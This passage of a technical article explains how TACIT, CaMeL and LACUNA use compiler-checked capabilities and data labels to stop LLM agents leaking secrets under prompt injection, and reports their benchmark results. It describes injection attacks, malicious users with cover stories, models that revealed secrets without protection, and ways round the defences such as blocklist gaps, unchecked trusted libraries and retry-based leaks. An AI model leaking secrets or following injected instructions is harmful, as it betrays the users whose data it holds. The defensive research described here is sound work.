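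The compiler infers most capture sets from the code and includes anything a function might use. If a logging object holds `out`, any function that uses the logger is treated as able to use `out`, even if the function never names `out` itself. A function with a smaller capture set can be used where one with a larger set is expected, but not the reverse. So where the host requires a pure function, the compiler rejects one that might use a file.

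The reachable set gives one bound for a whole program. Capture sets give a similar bound for each function, so one part of a program can write files while another part provably can't. They also limit how long access lasts. For example, TACIT's library can open a folder for a single block of code. If the block returns a function that would read a file later, the function's type still includes the expired capability, so the compiler rejects the program. A host using Miller's caretaker would have to cut off this access while the program was running.

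### Safe mode

Capture sets are useless if a program can make the compiler forget them. Ordinary Scala has several features that do this, so TACIT's design compiles generated code in a stricter mode. The official documentation, Scala's *Safe Mode*, lists its restrictions:

- Programs can't use unchecked casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type. A cast could relabel a function that writes to a file as a pure one.
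- Programs can't use reflection at run time, because it can reach parts of an object that the types don't mention.
- Programs can't use the features and annotations that switch off checks.
- The compiler tracks changes to variables as well as access to files and networks. A pure function therefore can't smuggle out a secret by storing it in a variable that other code can read.
- Programs can use global objects from a library only if the library is itself safe.

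The last rule is an allowlist. It includes the parts of the standard library that the compiler assumes are safe, which exclude the global print functions, and any library written entirely in safe mode. Some existing code might need little change. In *Object Capabilities and Lightweight Affinity in Scala*, Haller and Loiko (2016) examined more than 75,000 lines of popular open-source Scala and found that between 21% and 79% of the classes in each project already followed a strict object-capability discipline. That discipline isn't identical to safe mode, so the figures are only a rough guide.

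TACIT's early release didn't yet use the compiler's safe mode. According to the README of lampepfl's *TACIT* in March 2026, the server enforced the restrictions by searching each program for forbidden text patterns. A developer who gave programs controlled access to a database also had to add patterns for Java's own database library, or programs could bypass the controls. The type checker therefore relied on a keyword blocklist. The developers planned to switch to safe mode, which would be a large improvement because it refuses any global library that nobody has approved.

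### The wrapper for classified data

The user tells TACIT which folders contain classified files. When a program reads one of these files, it gets the content inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can store the wrapper or pass it around, but the wrapper has no operation for taking the content out. To work on the content, the program gives a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, which runs the function on the content and wraps the result.

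`map` accepts only pure functions. Suppose the accounting application's report is classified, and its total is 1,250:

1. The program asks for the report and receives a `Classified[Report]`.
2. It gives `map` a function that reads the total. The function has the type `Report -> Int`, so the compiler accepts it, and the result is a wrapped 1,250.
3. If the function also writes the total to `out`, its type becomes `Report ->{out} Int`. The compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.
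4. If the program prints the wrapped total, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. The user sees 1,250 in a separate output that doesn't go back to the agent's model.

A pure function can affect the rest of the program only through its return value, which `map` wraps. The agent should therefore see the same thing whatever the total is, leaving aside how long the program takes and whether it finishes. This property is called noninterference.

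The program in this example can access both the report and the file, so limiting only what it can access would still allow the leak. TACIT lets the program use both but forbids it from passing data from one to the other. Odersky and colleagues point out that a container can't do this, because a leak between two permitted steps never crosses the container's boundary.

Ordinary pure functions can't do some tasks a user may want, such as summarizing a contract. For such tasks, TACIT offers `chat`, which sends wrapped text to a second language model that the user trusts, and wraps the reply. The first model can plan the work and write the program without seeing the contract. Instructions hidden in the contract could still make the second model write a misleading summary, but that model has no tools, and the program can't unwrap its reply.

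In one version of TACIT, if a function fails inside `map`, the agent doesn't see the error, because the message might contain part of the secret. The program then appears to have succeeded, and the user may get an empty answer. The model is instructed to return an explanatory message instead of raising an error.

### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and internal documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked for secrets outright in five of these and used a cover story in the other six, such as being an administrator who urgently needed to replace some passwords. They ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 as the agent's model.

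| Trials in which a secret leaked | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wrapper, injections | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Without the wrapper, malicious users | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| With the wrapper, all trials | 0 of 131 | 0 of 131 |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet was secure in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. The overall rate makes MiniMax look safer than it was, because most of the trials were injections that it resisted. When the user asked for the secrets, MiniMax usually revealed them.

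The models also remained useful with the wrapper. In the 120 trials with ordinary tasks, Sonnet answered correctly 99.2% of the time with the wrapper and 83.3% without it. MiniMax scored 90.0% with the wrapper and 88.3% without it. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection, so its higher score with the wrapper doesn't mean that the wrapper makes it more capable.

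The researchers built this benchmark themselves, around the property that TACIT is designed to guarantee. They counted a leak only if secret text appeared in the agent's output. With the wrapper, that output contains asterisks even if the model cooperates with an attacker, so a perfect score mostly confirms that the software works as designed. The result is also statistically modest, because a system that leaked in one trial out of 44 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 131.

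The attacks also targeted the model more than the compiler. Some injections included ready-made Scala that read the secret files, but the paper doesn't describe compiler experts searching for a program that the type checker wrongly accepts. The people who attacked n8n, vm2 and Monty looked for that kind of fault. TACIT's score is good evidence that a model tricked by an injection won't leak wrapped secrets, but much weaker evidence that TACIT would stop a hostile author who studies Scala's compiler.

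### What TACIT takes on trust

TACIT's trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled program, TACIT's own library and the second language model. In earlier papers, Odersky and several co-authors gave computer-checked proofs that the underlying type system is sound. Odersky and colleagues say a further argument is needed to show that safe mode provides its promised guarantees. TACIT therefore lacks a complete proof like those that exist for some JavaScript subsets.

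A programmer can also declare a library trusted with the annotation `@assumeSafe`, which makes the library available to generated code even if it uses features that safe mode forbids. This is useful for a cache, for example, which changes a hidden variable but never changes the answers it returns. But the compiler doesn't check that the library is actually safe. Scala's documentation gives another example, an object that sends email after asking the user to confirm. The object declares no capability, so a supposedly pure function could apparently call it with a secret, which would leak unless the user noticed and refused to confirm.

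Even experts can get such declarations wrong, and the mistakes can survive in a widely used library. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at EPFL, describes one in the standard library's `Try`, which runs a piece of code and stores either its result or its error. Its type declared the stored value free of capabilities. But a program can later make `Try` raise the error again, which uses a capability that the original code held. The researchers fixed this by adding types for values that keep only certain kinds of capability, and proved the extended system sound in the proof checker Lean. They don't report that anyone used the mistake to reach a file or steal data.

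The host's settings matter just as much:

- The user has to list the classified folders. A password in any other file is ordinary text.
- In the README's examples, the generated program itself names the folder, commands and web hosts it wants. The listed settings don't include a limit on what it may name. To bound the program's reach, and not just the flow of classified data, the host's engineers would seem to need a narrower library for each task.
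- The type of `chat` says that it is pure, but the host has to make that true. TACIT accepts the address of any compatible model service. If a user enters the address of a cloud service, classified documents go there with the compiler's approval.
- TACIT controls only the programs sent to it. The README advises users to turn off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web pages, because the agent could otherwise use those instead.

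External commands are another gap because the compiler cannot control what they do once a program starts them. A command may read a classified file without any wrapper. An optional strict mode blocks common file commands, but this is another blocklist. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding outer isolation where security is critical.

TACIT also doesn't stop a program from leaking a fact through how long it takes or whether it finishes.

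### CaMeL: tracking the data at run time

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) puts the labels on data instead of code. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted material, such as web pages and emails, but can only return values. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches two labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they don't themselves give access to anything.

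Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The program uses the second model to get the amount and the account number, and the interpreter labels both as coming from the email. When the program calls the payment function, a policy written by the host's engineers checks the labels and allows or refuses the payment. The labels are needed because an injection in the email can change the account number, even though it can't add steps to the program.

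Odersky and colleagues argue that TACIT has two advantages over CaMeL. TACIT accepts most of Scala, whereas CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions, because tracking data through arbitrary functions is hard. CaMeL also loses its labels when a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, whose changeable types, exceptions and reflection make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a language designed for security.

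Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two faults in how CaMeL tracks data. First, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. If a secret decides whether a variable changes, CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when it changes. Otherwise the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges the same fault in its version and leaves the fix to future work.

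A compiler can handle this better because it checks both branches of a condition, whichever one will run. In TACIT, a pure function can't change an outside variable in either branch.

The second fault is in the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, which lets the model try again after CaMeL's policy blocks a program. Nothing tracks what the model learns from being blocked. Each refusal reveals very little, but many attempts could reveal a whole secret. Garby and colleagues avoid this in their system by moving the loop inside the tracked language and letting the agent practice on made-up data first. They proved noninterference for the whole language in Lean. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes, and an agent can still deliberately override some labels.

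### LACUNA: using the surrounding program as the permission list

In May 2026 the group at EPFL described a related system, LACUNA. A programmer writes an ordinary Scala program and leaves a gap where a language model should supply code. At the gap, the programmer specifies the task and the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches the gap, the model fills it, and the compiler checks the new code as if the programmer had written it there.

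The names visible at that point, known as the scope, determine what the generated code can use. If `get_total` is in scope but the account isn't, the code can read the total but can't close the account. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate permission list, but can easily grant too much by accident, since any database connection in scope is available too. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, warn that the protection is only as tight as the scope the developer provides.

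The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance doesn't change. STELP, by contrast, can stop a program after it has written to a database. In LACUNA, accepted code can still fail halfway, for example if a network connection drops.

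LACUNA doesn't require safe mode, though Zhao and colleagues recommend it. Without it, generated code can use reflection or start an external program even if no capability in scope allows it. They say such code should be treated like any other untrusted code.

### How the three systems did on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark for prompt injection, with tasks in banking, office work, the chat service Slack, and travel. Testing TACIT on it partly answers the objection that Odersky and colleagues wrote their own safety test. The table gives the share of user tasks each agent completed and the number of injections that achieved the attacker's goal. There were about 950 attacks for each model and system. The figures for CaMeL come from its developers.

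| Model and system | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
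| o4-mini-high, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

The one successful attack on TACIT is a weak example of failure. The user asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

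TACIT's low count is only partly due to the type checker. In this test, most functions that read emails, messages or reviews returned wrapped text, so the injections never reached the agent's main model. Garby and colleagues make a similar point about designs in which one model plans and another reads. They found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in banking, the attack needs a tool that the agent's program would never call, so the design defeats most of these attacks without relying on data-flow checks.

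Limits on data flow also can't detect every harmful instruction. Garby and colleagues' agent failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The user had asked the agent to follow the file, so a rule that blocked the attack would also have blocked the task.

LACUNA's eight failures are more worrying. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining risk to capabilities that a task needs, which an attacker may get the model to misuse.

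### What the restrictions cost

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's usefulness on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, TACIT did far better on travel tasks, where CaMeL almost always failed. Neither system is clearly more useful overall. The table also has no results for an unprotected agent, so it can't show how much either design reduces task completion.

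The researchers compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers of an airline and a shop. They ran each task ten times.

| Tasks solved | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

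TACIT was slightly ahead in every case. Odersky and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from clearly structured results and the compiler's error messages. But on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax repaired 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five faults.

On τ²-bench, only 0.32% to 7.93% of programs needed a second attempt, depending on the model and the type of customer, and those programs needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. Many errors were unrelated to security, such as misuse of the dollar sign, which has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Checking a typical program takes less than a second, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write it.

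These tests mainly measure whether models can write Scala. The airline and retail functions return ordinary data without a `Classified` wrapper, so the agents didn't have to work around hidden information. A model that writes typed code easily can still be unable to finish a task if the rules forbid an information flow the task requires.

Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL show how large that second drawback can be. When they switched on the policies for its banking tasks, the share of tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. They also report that TypeGuard, a system that checks Haskell programs, went from 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8 when its policies were on. Many of the failed tasks needed a flow that the policies prohibit, such as paying an account named in an untrusted file.

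The researchers' own agent, using GPT-5.2 with the agent's checks on, completed 75% of the banking tasks. It could do this partly because the model may mark certain untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the program, before it has read any of that data. When the researchers removed this option, the other two models they tested completed fewer tasks. Both successful attacks depended on the option.

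LACUNA's results suggest that having a model write Scala can also lower its success rate. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of tasks on τ²-bench, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for retail tasks. It rejected 89% of the code that a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote for telephone-service tasks, though that model did almost as badly there with tool calls. The comparison with TACIT isn't exact, because LACUNA used different models, ran each task once and asked for more complicated programs. Still, rejecting a program protects the host without helping the user, so a strict language's effect on task success depends heavily on how well the model can write it.
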